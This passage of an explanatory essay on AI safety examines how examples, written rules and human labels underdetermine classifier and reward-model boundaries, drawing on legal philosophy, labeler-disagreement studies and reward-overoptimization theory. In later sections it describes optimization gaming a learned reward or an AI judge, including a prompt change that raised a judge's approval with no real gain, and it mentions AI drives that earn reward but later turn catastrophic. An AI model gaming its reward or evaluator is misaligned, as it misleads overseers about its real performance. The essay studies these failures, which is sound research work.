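In both rows about photos, the copies varied around 20 times as much on the stress test as on the ordinary test. These differences are among the largest the researchers found. With brighter photos, for example, the standard deviation was only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

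The language tests measured reliance on stereotypes. A model might rate "a nurse is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and the researchers checked how closely such gaps followed the actual share of women in each job. Some copies of the model followed it much more closely than others, and scores on the ordinary test barely predicted which ones did. Choosing the copy with the best score would therefore do little to control how much it relied on stereotypes.

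The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. Copies of a model that classifies skin conditions also varied on particular skin types, but most of that variation could have been due to chance. Only one skin type showed a difference that was harder to attribute to chance, and the researchers call those results exploratory.

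More data doesn't necessarily help if it is more of the same kind. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic in which β is the number of people an infected person infects per day and D is how many days that person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

A disease with a transmission rate of β = 1.25 per day and an infectious period of D = 1 day grows at 0.25 per day, as does one with β = 0.3 and D = 20. A forecaster can't distinguish them from early case counts, however precise the counts are. But in the standard model, the first disease peaks with about 2 percent of the population infected at once and the second with about 53 percent. To predict the peak, the forecaster needs other evidence, such as tests of how long patients stay infectious. Likewise, another thousand pictures of vans wouldn't help the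 park camera classify scooters, but one picture of a scooter would.

These models are small and old by current standards, and naming objects is not the same as drawing a safety boundary. The larger photo model, which was first trained on 300 million other images, gives some idea of the effect of scale. On ordinary photos, any two copies of it disagreed about 9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the standard model. On photos of the same kinds of objects in unusual settings, the figures were 25 and 51 percent. The larger model's copies disagreed much less in both cases, but their disagreement almost tripled on the unusual photos, while the standard model's doubled. The larger model's copies also all started from the same pretrained network, so copies trained separately from the beginning might have differed more.

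### Written rules have the same gap

So far the argument counts against examples. It would favor the sign at the gate only if written rules did better.

H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher who made the park rule famous in 1958, argued that "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes ordinary cars, and a surrounding area of cases that the word doesn't decide, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. Suppose some veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is heavy and has an engine, so all four boundaries in the first table would flag it, but it's far from obvious that the rule forbids it.

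In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart compared rules with examples. One father tells his son that men must take off their hats in church. Another takes off his own hat and tells the boy to watch how to behave. The second boy has to guess whether what matters is the hat, the hand that removes it or how quickly it comes off. The first boy's instructions seem clear, but sooner or later a case will arise that the words don't settle. Hart concluded that the difference in certainty between the two methods is much smaller than it looks, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined.

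Adding a second rule to explain the first doesn't close the gap, for a reason given in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Let "quus" give the same answers as "plus" for smaller numbers, but give 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Every answer this person has ever calculated fits both. If they object that they were following the rule for counting two heaps together, a skeptic can ask how they know that "counting" has always meant counting and not some quus-like variant. Any further explanation uses words that people also learned from a finite number of examples. On Kripke's reading, nothing in a person's past settles which rule they were following, and we can say that someone is following a rule because a community largely agrees on how to apply it to new cases.

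At this level, rules and examples both work only if whoever applies them goes on as the author would, but they differ in practice. A rule in code, such as "flag anything with an engine", gives a definite verdict once the software has determined whether there is an engine, though it may be a verdict that nobody wants. A trained camera is just as definite, since it gives some verdict on every picture, but the labels did not settle which definite boundary the council would get.

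Kaplow's (1992) economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes a legal rule from a looser standard by when each gets its content. "No vehicles over 50 kilograms" has most of its content before anyone reaches the gate, whereas "no unreasonable vehicles" gets it when an official decides about a particular visitor. Rules generally cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules cost less overall when the same question comes up often. This favors the camera, which may judge thousands of visitors a day. But although training fixes the camera's content in advance, as with a rule, visitors can't look up that content before they set out. A judge who applies a standard can at least explain the decision, and a higher court can correct it.

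People also rarely rely on written rules alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that contracts almost always have gaps. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas. People leave such things out because they can't think of everything, drafting takes time, a court couldn't verify some of the facts, or they expect to sort out the rest later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers misspecify rewards for much the same reasons and mostly can't avoid it.

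Incomplete contracts work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A worker paid only to move boxes will still walk around a vase that appears in the way, knowing that breaking it would bring blame or a bill. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. A fixed rule about vases wouldn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, so nobody cares about the vase, and then that the vase is so sacred that the patients themselves would want it spared. They conjecture that any robust solution will need a way for machines to consult human norms outside the reward, as the worker does.

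This makes the usual comparison between written rules and learned boundaries somewhat unfair to both. Written rules seem to work well when sensible people interpret them, and badly when a program follows them with no sense of their purpose, as the one that flipped the brick had no sense of what a stack was for. A learned boundary could also work well or badly, depending on how much the learner already knows.

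### Learners that already know what a vehicle is

The best case for learned boundaries is that the learner shares the background that makes people prefer green to grue. A model that has read a large part of what people have written already distinguishes vans from pushchairs and has seen countless arguments about rules and their purposes, so the boundaries it learns easily are likely to be ones that people use. A few examples then only have to indicate which familiar concept is meant, much as one picture of a van and the word "vehicle" would be enough for a new clerk. On this view, examples still underdetermine the boundary in theory, but this matters much less in practice.

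Methods that developers already use provide some evidence for this. Mu and colleagues' grading model needed little human labeling, presumably because it could already recognize an apology.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concludes from OpenAI's GPT-4 that specifying human values has turned out to be easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected. Researchers at MIRI, a nonprofit, had long warned that human values are too complex to write into a machine. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had illustrated this with a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building. If the wisher asks only for her to be farther from the building, a literal-minded genie could grant the wish by throwing her out of it. Barnett argues that GPT-4 usually does what people mean, not what they literally say, and that it can tell good outcomes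 from bad ones about as well as an average person. People can also see and use its answers. Barnett makes clear that this doesn't mean GPT-4 *cares* about human values.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the argument had never been about understanding. He said a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would obviously be able to predict what people approve of. The hard part, in his view, is getting something so complicated into its preferences, and better predictions do little to help with that. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had misread the post, which explicitly said that MIRI had never doubted the understanding. The post's claim was about having a usable function that a developer could consult.

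One participant reduced this to a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, objected that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve much. Others thought the analogy failed because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions. When Bensinger asked how a system's skill with language would help, someone answered that developers could make systems reason in readable text.

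For the specification problem, the phone call is a better idea than Bensinger suggests. A council that could phone a sensible resident about every odd visitor would make far fewer bad decisions than one using the rule "flag anything with an engine". Bensinger's objection matters more for a superintelligence that might not act on the answer. Barnett's "average human" standard may work for judging whether a burned mother counts as rescued, but residents might split evenly over bicycles, and then their average isn't what the council intended. A model can share human concepts without identifying which of several human boundaries the council wants.

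### Stating, applying and being moved

The debate conflates three claims about a model: that it can state human judgments, that it applies them reliably, and that they motivate its actions.

The evidence for the first is strong. By 2025 the Qwen Team trusted language models enough to have them vote on many of the labels for its safety classifier. Capable chat models can also readily explain why an ambulance should be let into a park, which is already more than hand-written code could do.

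Reliable application is a stricter requirement, and the evidence for it is weaker. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) discusses a study by Buyl and colleagues of the preference labels that developers use to train models. Buyl and colleagues sorted comparisons by whether the stated principles favored the same answer, conflicted, or favored neither. A large portion fell into the last two groups, where the labeler, a person or a model, has to choose without the principles settling the matter. Those cases may just fall in Hart's open area, and tests of AI companies' own specifications also find ambiguous passages. But labelers also disagreed when the principles all favored the same answer. Those disagreements are harder to attribute to the text, although the labelers may have read the principles differently from the researchers.

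A model can also do better at judging than at acting. Many tests ask a model which of two prepared answers is better, but in use it writes its own, so a good score doesn't establish that it will apply the same judgment to everything it writes. Razeghi shows that the two error rates can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the prepared answers and the model's own, which is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any group of answers. If that distance is 0.2, a model with a 3 percent error rate on the prepared answers could have a rate of up to 23 percent on its own. This is an upper limit, and the real difference may be much smaller.

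In the same discussion of Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik proposed a practical test of robustness, which was whether developers could make language models resist jailbreaks without additional filters on inputs and outputs. Anthropic still put separate classifiers around Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This suggests that Anthropic didn't want to depend on the model alone in the most dangerous areas, though a cautious company might add classifiers even to a very reliable model.

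Yudkowsky's concern is the third claim, where underdetermination arises again because many different motives would produce the same well-behaved answers during training. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI systems will end up with strange drives that happened to earn reward and later turn catastrophic. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that the concern is serious for unfamiliar inputs and more powerful systems, but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky does. Training scores can't settle this disagreement, since both sides expect good behavior in training.

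For a safety classifier to work, only the first two claims need to be true. The park camera pursues no goals of its own, so it would do its job if its verdicts matched the council's wishes, however it reached them. For an agent that chooses its own actions, the third claim must be true as well. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for components that only classify, provided that nobody trains another system to get past them.

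## What does a classifier learn when its labelers disagree?

A finite set of labels doesn't fully determine a boundary, even when every label is correct. Often the labelers also disagree, and it isn't clear which label is correct. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) report in *Jury Learning* that in tasks such as spotting toxic comments, misinformation or disease, up to a third of expert labelers disagree with each other about an average example. Developers usually settle these disagreements by majority vote, so the classifier learns the most popular answer. Whether that is sensible depends on why the labelers disagreed.

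### Three reasons for a split vote

Suppose 20 clerks label a picture of a woman riding a mobility scooter through the park gate, and 9 of them call it a violation. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement, any of which could explain this result:

| Source | What the nine clerks did | Remedy |
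|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | They flagged a van on the road behind her, outside the park | Better training and quality checks |
| Ambiguous instructions | They took "vehicle" to include mobility scooters | Clearer instructions |
| Different values | They knew the council wanted their opinion of scooters, and they think a park should have no motors at all | A discussion about whose views should count |

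The wrong remedy for disagreement can be useless or harmful. Clearer instructions don't help a clerk who is looking at the wrong part of the picture. Training the clerks to drop their own opinions would produce agreement, but the labels would then reflect only the trainer's opinion.

Ambiguity and values are hard to separate. Oesterling and colleagues mention a principle that asks AI to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but any clarification would favor some people's idea of freedom over others'. Likewise, if the council clarifies that "vehicle" includes mobility scooters, it also decides what disabled visitors may do.

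A majority vote records "allowed" in all three cases, so the label doesn't show which case produced it. Voting works well against independent mistakes. If each of five clerks makes a random mistake a fifth of the time, the majority is wrong only about 6 percent of the time. But suppose nobody makes mistakes, and 40 percent of all clerks sincerely consider scooters a violation. A random panel of five will then record a violation about 32 percent of the time, so the label depends on who is on the panel. A panel of 101 would record "allowed" about 98 percent of the time. The larger panel makes the label more stable, but it removes the minority's opinion from the data as thoroughly as it removes random mistakes. According to Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, most labeling tasks use only three to five people per conversation, so developers often get unstable labels.

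Majority labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxic-comment classifier that scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.73 when the evaluation accounted for labels that disagreed with the majority.

### Reading a labeler's rules from the labels

To choose a remedy, a developer has to find out what each labeler was responding to. Asking them takes time, and psychologists have found that people often can't accurately explain how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead fitted a small, readable model to each labeler, using only the labels.

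They first had the language model GPT-4o list the words and phrases relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and chatbot answers with safety labels. They then merged similar items, for example "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Software marked which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. The last step was to find the concepts that best predict when a particular labeler says "unsafe". In one version of the model,

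$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j c_j\Big), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

where c_j is 1 if concept j occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't, w_j is the weight this labeler seems to give it, b is a starting value, and σ turns the total into a probability. The other version is a list of rules, each of which marks a text as unsafe if certain concepts occur together. In both versions a concept can count only toward "unsafe", because the researchers wanted to avoid silly rules such as "safe if it mentions food".

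The researchers tested the method on five AI labelers, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family. The readable models correctly predicted between 71 and 83 percent of these labelers' verdicts on new texts. That is impressive for such simple models, but it leaves 17 to 29 percent of the verdicts unexplained. In another test, GPT-4o labeled the texts twice, once with an instruction to treat weapons as safe and once with the same instruction for drugs. The models fitted to these labels correctly showed which topic GPT-4o had ignored each time.

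Each pair of the five AI labelers gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 percent of the BeaverTails samples about drugs and weapons. Earlier studies found that people disagree about safety even more than language models do, so Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if the BeaverTails team relabeled its data with different people. Better instructions might lower that number, because BeaverTails comes without detailed guidelines and each model had to use its own idea of what is unsafe. But AI judges also disagree about long and detailed specifications, as a later section describes.

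### 350 conversations, 123 raters

To study human labelers, Oesterling and colleagues used 350 conversations from DICES, a dataset by Aroyo and colleagues. In each conversation, which ran at most five turns, a person tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. 123 raters in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, and safety experts supplied reference labels. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's last reply. Oesterling and colleagues compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels, then read the conversations where the two sets of rules disagreed.

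Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the *user* said something harmful, even though the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when a user made an offensive remark and the chatbot cheerfully changed the subject, because they thought it had let the remark stand. Still others objected to friendly follow-up questions, which can encourage a user to say more about a harmful topic. In the examples the researchers show, the experts had labeled the reply as safe.

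Oesterling and colleagues classify the first of these patterns as a misunderstanding of the task, and the complaints about changing the subject and asking questions as signs of an ambiguous policy. But the task's design may have caused the misunderstanding. The rating screen highlighted the last reply, while the questions, as Aroyo and colleagues describe them, were about whether the *conversation* contained harmful content, unfair bias or misinformation. A rater who judged the whole conversation may have been answering the question on the screen. If so, the designers should rewrite the question rather than give the raters more training.

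Some of the odd rules may also come from careless raters. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, and reported results for the remaining 104. Oesterling and colleagues evidently kept all 123, since they count 43,050 ratings, which is 123 for each of the 350 conversations.

They also looked for differences in values by fitting models to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Raters with a college education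 labeled this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labeled it safe. The researchers don't claim that age or education caused these differences, and they warn against using the results to predict any individual's views.

### What the majority vote erased

Oesterling and colleagues compared the groups' rules with rules fitted to the overall majority. Most groups had rules of their own that identified conversations the group considered unsafe and the majority considered safe. A classifier trained on the majority's labels would not learn that these groups saw any harm in those conversations. The groups' own rules explained a smaller share of the disagreements for women, white raters, Gen Z and college graduates. Each of these was the largest group in its category, so its rules were already close to the majority's.

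Because no concept can count toward "safe", the method can detect the erasure of groups that are stricter than the majority, but not of groups that find the majority too strict. The researchers suggest adding the missing rules from underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, which has the same limitation. Everything that any group flags would then count as unsafe, and the classifier could only become stricter. For the park, this would mean banning whatever any group of residents objects to, including the woman's scooter. Someone has to choose that policy, though it may be the right one for some harms.

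The researchers acknowledge that their models show what labelers disagree about but not why. A rater who objects to a change of subject may have read the instructions differently or may hold different values about confronting offensive remarks, and the label would be the same in either case. The readable models show developers where to look, but people still have to determine which of the three sources explains each case.

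### Borderline cases and unstable answers

Disagreement matters most near the boundary. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, deliberately selected hard prompts from WildGuardMix, another public safety dataset. They kept those to which a set of trained classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, and collected 1,724 new labels for 1,275 prompts. More than one person labeled 225 of the prompts, which let the researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

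$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which two labelers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The labelers had a kappa of 0.55 when judging whether a prompt was safe or harmful. If both had called half of the prompts harmful, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they agreed on about 78 percent of prompts. The new labels matched the dataset's original ones on 72 percent of the prompts.

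People would surely agree more often about ordinary messages, but clear cases hardly help to locate a boundary. On the hard cases, a different team of labelers would have given the classifier different labels to learn from.

Imperfect labels can still be useful. The labelers also wrote a sentence about what each user was trying to achieve, and the researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to produce both the sentence and the label. Its average score on five safety tests rose from 0.749 to 0.792, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. One of the five tests comes from the same source as the training prompts. The sentences could also help diagnose disagreements. If two labelers both write that the user wants bomb-making instructions for a novel, but only one calls the prompt harmful, their disagreement doesn't come from misreading the prompt.

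Some labelers also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth source of disagreement, which is that people give answers when they have no settled opinion. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one dataset, the same person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7 percent of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

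When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent labelers, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of the prompts. Inconsistent labelers gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their noise didn't cancel out. This doesn't establish that the consistent labelers are right. Someone who gives every prompt a 100 is perfectly consistent, and such labelers may account for part of the gap. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent labelers improves the trained model. They recommend repeating a few items in every labeling task, which takes little effort and reveals unstable answers. Repeated items can't reveal that one labeler always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "supportive", because both are consistent.

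### When the principles agree and the labeler doesn't

An explicit set of principles might seem to leave labelers less room. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much room remains. This is the study of preference labels that Razeghi discusses, and its three groups of answer pairs have exact definitions:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favors an answer, and no principle favors the other.
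- *Conflict*: at least two principles favor different answers.
- *Indifference*: no principle favors either answer.

If a user asks about a headache, "take an aspirin" fits a principle of being helpful, while "see a doctor" fits a principle of referring people to experts, so the two principles conflict. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, since a single principle can establish it if the rest are neutral.

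Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public datasets of human choices between pairs of responses, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, the human labels contradicted it in 28.9 percent of cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4 percent in the PKU data. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary. Reward models trained on these choices contradicted the consensus in about 22 percent of cases in the Anthropic data and 13 percent in the PKU data, nearly as often as the people did, though not necessarily in the same cases.

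A label that goes against the consensus isn't necessarily arbitrary, because it may follow a criterion that isn't among the 21 principles. The labelers had not been working from those principles. Neither dataset comes with a full list of its own, so Buyl and colleagues borrowed the 21 from a separate project that gathered principles from the public. Anthropic had largely let its labelers use their own intuitions about what is helpful and harmful.

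In this study, GPT-4o decided what each principle favors, and the researchers acknowledge that even a principle such as "reject cruelty" takes judgment to apply. When GPT-4o chose between the answers directly, it went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, as expected, since it had produced that consensus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it in 9.3 percent of cases in the Anthropic data and 6.9 percent in the PKU data, and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6 and 7.7 percent. So some of the human departures from the consensus are probably disagreements with GPT-4o's reading of the principles. But humans went against the consensus three times as often as Claude in the Anthropic data, so GPT-4o's particular reading is unlikely to explain all of their departures.

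Labelers use criteria that nobody gave them. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, studied 5,372 comments by people who had rated the safety of AI-generated images. The task offered categories such as violent, sexual and stereotyped. Commenters also complained about distorted faces, poor image quality and pictures that didn't match the prompt, and they mentioned fear 233 times, often about images that fit none of the harmful categories. One picture showed a sleeping man covered in what the prompt called red paint. Most of the people who gave a reason chose "violent", and some explained that others would think it was blood. Only about one rating in six came with a comment, so the commenters may not be typical. Still, a classifier trained on such labels could learn to treat a distorted face as a safety problem.

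### Choosing a jury

Developers don't have to average the disagreement away. Gordon and colleagues built a system that learns to predict how each individual labeler would rate a new comment. The person deploying it then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women drawn evenly from four ethnic groups. The system picks labelers from the dataset who match the description, predicts their ratings and takes the average. It repeats this with many random juries of the same makeup and reports the median:

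$$\hat{y}(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{t = 1,\dots,N} \; \frac{1}{12} \sum_{j \in J_t} \hat{y}_j(x)$$

where J_t is the jury in round t and ŷ_j(x) is the predicted rating by juror j of comment x. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

The team asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging whether comments were toxic. The share of non-white jurors on these juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times that in the dataset. The juries changed the verdict on 14 percent of the comments. The system's average error in predicting the jurors' individual ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone.

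The 14 percent shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts are better, because there is no neutral jury to check them against. Jury learning moves a decision but hides less of it, because someone chooses the jury openly. In an ordinary majority vote, the choice depends on who happened to sign up for the labeling job.

Jury learning handles disagreement over values much better than disagreement from other sources. A simulated juror repeats the mistakes of a labeler who misread the task, so a developer would have to find such labelers first. The method also can't simulate jurors from a group that never labeled anything. It therefore needs data with many ratings per item and a record of who gave each one. DICES provides this for chatbot replies. For image generators, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset in which raters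 from many combinations of demographic groups judged the results of 1,000 prompts.

### Does recovering the criteria mean writing rules again?

A more ambitious reply is that a program can recover the hidden criteria by working backward from the choices to a written description. Findeis and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a set of human choices into a short list of principles that would explain them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, go further by not having to guess in advance what might matter. Their method represents the difference between two answers as a list of numbers and trains a small network to rebuild that list from a few recurring features, about four per pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A statistical model then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance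 of being chosen, holding the length of the answers constant.

On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but visitors preferred the chatbot that complied. In the Anthropic data, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, so their models are trained on opposite preferences about the same behavior.

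Movva and colleagues also tried correcting the data by reversing the recorded winner in up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 8.9 percent of cases on a standard test, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A model trained on the changed data picked it in 46.2 percent, with no clear loss on the other parts of the test. It was still wrong more often than right, but the improvement is large for so few changes.

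The researchers could not have learned to do this from the data. The visitors actually preferred the unsafe answers, and the researchers overruled them because they had their own idea of what a model should do. So recovering the criteria does return the designer to a kind of rule-writing, since someone has to read the criteria and decide which to keep.

The designer also can't simply adopt the recovered sentences as rules. In a third dataset, Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. As a rule, this would be "avoid sustainability". But three quarters of the labelers placed themselves in the political center or on the left, and in most of the examples the researchers read, sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The labelers were apparently rejecting irrelevant answers, so the recovered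 sentence describes their choices accurately but gets their reason wrong. Their choices still underdetermine the rule, even when the pattern is described in plain English.

The descriptions are also incomplete. In predicting people's choices, the readable features achieved 67 percent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest of what the reward model learned has no written description, so a designer who wants its full accuracy has to rely on criteria that nobody has read.

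Even so, correcting a draft is easier than writing one from scratch. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with about 900 people, half of whom chose between actions in moral dilemmas and half between movies. After each choice, a program showed them what it had inferred about their preferences, which they could confirm or change. Restricting the program to about ten readable dimensions, such as a movie's emotional depth, made it better at predicting new choices, and people's corrections improved the predictions further.

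Someone choosing a movie is the best authority on their own taste, though. A clerk who reads "you seem to flag scooters when there are children nearby" can confirm that they do this, but not that the council wants it, so the recovered criteria have to go back to the councillors. The councillors would be in a much better position than when they put up the sign, because they could see which questions it had left open and how the clerks had been answering them. But they would have to settle those questions in words, which the next clerk would have to interpret.

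## Does a learned reward survive being optimized?

The park camera doesn't influence which vehicles turn up at the gate, so if it misclassifies an odd one, the mistake does harm only as often as that vehicle appears. A mistake in a reward model is a bigger problem because developers train another model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model for the town's patrol robot scores a strange kind of patrol that no resident has ever seen far too highly, training will tend to steer the robot toward that patrol.

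### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, to their backflip comparisons. For language models, developers apply it to the learned scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the first answer leads by t points, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Training minimizes the sum of −ln P over all comparisons, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person actually made. A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the chosen answer scores one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. A reward model therefore learns which answers are better than others but has no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable.

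People usually compare answers that the model wrote before it trained on the reward model's scores. That training changes the model's answers, and the reward model has to score the new ones too. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward model's errors therefore depend on the optimization itself, which changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. This distribution shift favors answers with high scores, and some answers have high scores because the reward model is wrong about them.

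### One wrong score in a thousand

Suppose the true value of a model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model scores them correctly except for one answer in 1,000, which is worthless but gets the highest score. The average error is only about 0.001, and a test on 500 random answers would miss the problem 61 percent of the time.

Now let the model write n answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n sampling. The system returns a worthless answer whenever there is at least one among the n, which happens with probability

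$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

| Answers to choose from | Chance of returning a worthless one | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 |

Choosing from more answers helps a lot at first. Beyond about 31, the growing risk of a worthless answer outweighs the gain from having more good ones. Choosing from 1,000 gives a worse result than picking at random. The learned score rises throughout, so someone watching only that score would see steady progress.

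A formula with a rare bug would fail in the same way. Not every error is this dangerous, though. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if every score were too high by the same amount, the ranking would still be right and selection would do no harm. The harm comes from errors that put bad answers at the top. Optimization can also happen without training. In a production system that Wahi describes, an automatic change to a prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, mostly by adopting wording that the judge tended to approve. The system's job was to identify defects, and it did so no more precisely than before.

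### What low error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a small average error is enough. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and D the distribution of situations s and actions a in the training data. The error is the average difference between R̂ and R under D, as a fraction of the range of R. Regret measures how much an agent π loses by the standard of the true reward:

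$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max J_R - J_R(\pi)}{\max J_R - \min J_R}$$

where J_R(π) is the total true reward that π can expect. The best possible agent has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. The data distribution D is *safe* for an error ε and a regret limit L if *every* learned reward with an error of at most ε leads to an optimized agent with a regret below L.

Their first theorem is encouraging. If D gives every combination of situation and action at least some probability, then for any limit L above 0 there is an ε small enough to make D safe. It is sufficient that

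$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range}\, J_R}{\text{range}\, R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

where γ is the discount on future rewards. Without the √2, the factors in front of the minimum never multiply to more than 1, so the rarest combination in the data largely decides how small ε must be. If that combination makes up a millionth of the data and the town can accept a regret of 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved by more than a factor of √2. A language model can write so many different answers that the rarest will be far less likely than one in a million.

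In practice, a developer trains until the error reaches some fixed ε. The data distribution D is then unsafe if some agent has a regret of at least L and its behavior makes up less than ε of the data, because a reward model could give that behavior very high scores and still have a small average error if it was right about everything else. If there are at least 1/ε such agents, and no two of them ever do the same thing in the same situation, then no data distribution is safe, because they can't all have a share of the data larger than ε. If ε is 1 percent, a hundred such agents are enough.

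Fluri and colleagues also considered regularization, here a penalty for moving away from a reference agent, usually the model before this training. If the error is small enough, the optimized agent does better than the reference agent. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, the data is still unsafe if the worst agent's behavior is rare enough in it, and how rare it has to be depends on the penalty.

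They proved a similar result for the usual way of training language models on human feedback. The penalty there is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model. If r(x, y) is the learned score of an answer y to a prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

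$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose every answer scores 0 except a bad one, which the starting model writes with probability p. If the bad answer scores β ln(1/p), the trained model will write it about half the time. With β = 0.1, that score is 0.69 for an answer that occurs once in 1,000 and 1.38 for one that occurs once in a million. A bad answer that is a thousand times rarer therefore needs a scoring error only twice as large to have the same effect, and that error adds 500 times less to the average error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible answers. The reward correlates with quality in ordinary use, but training shifts the model toward the worst answer, which it originally gave only 2 percent of the time.

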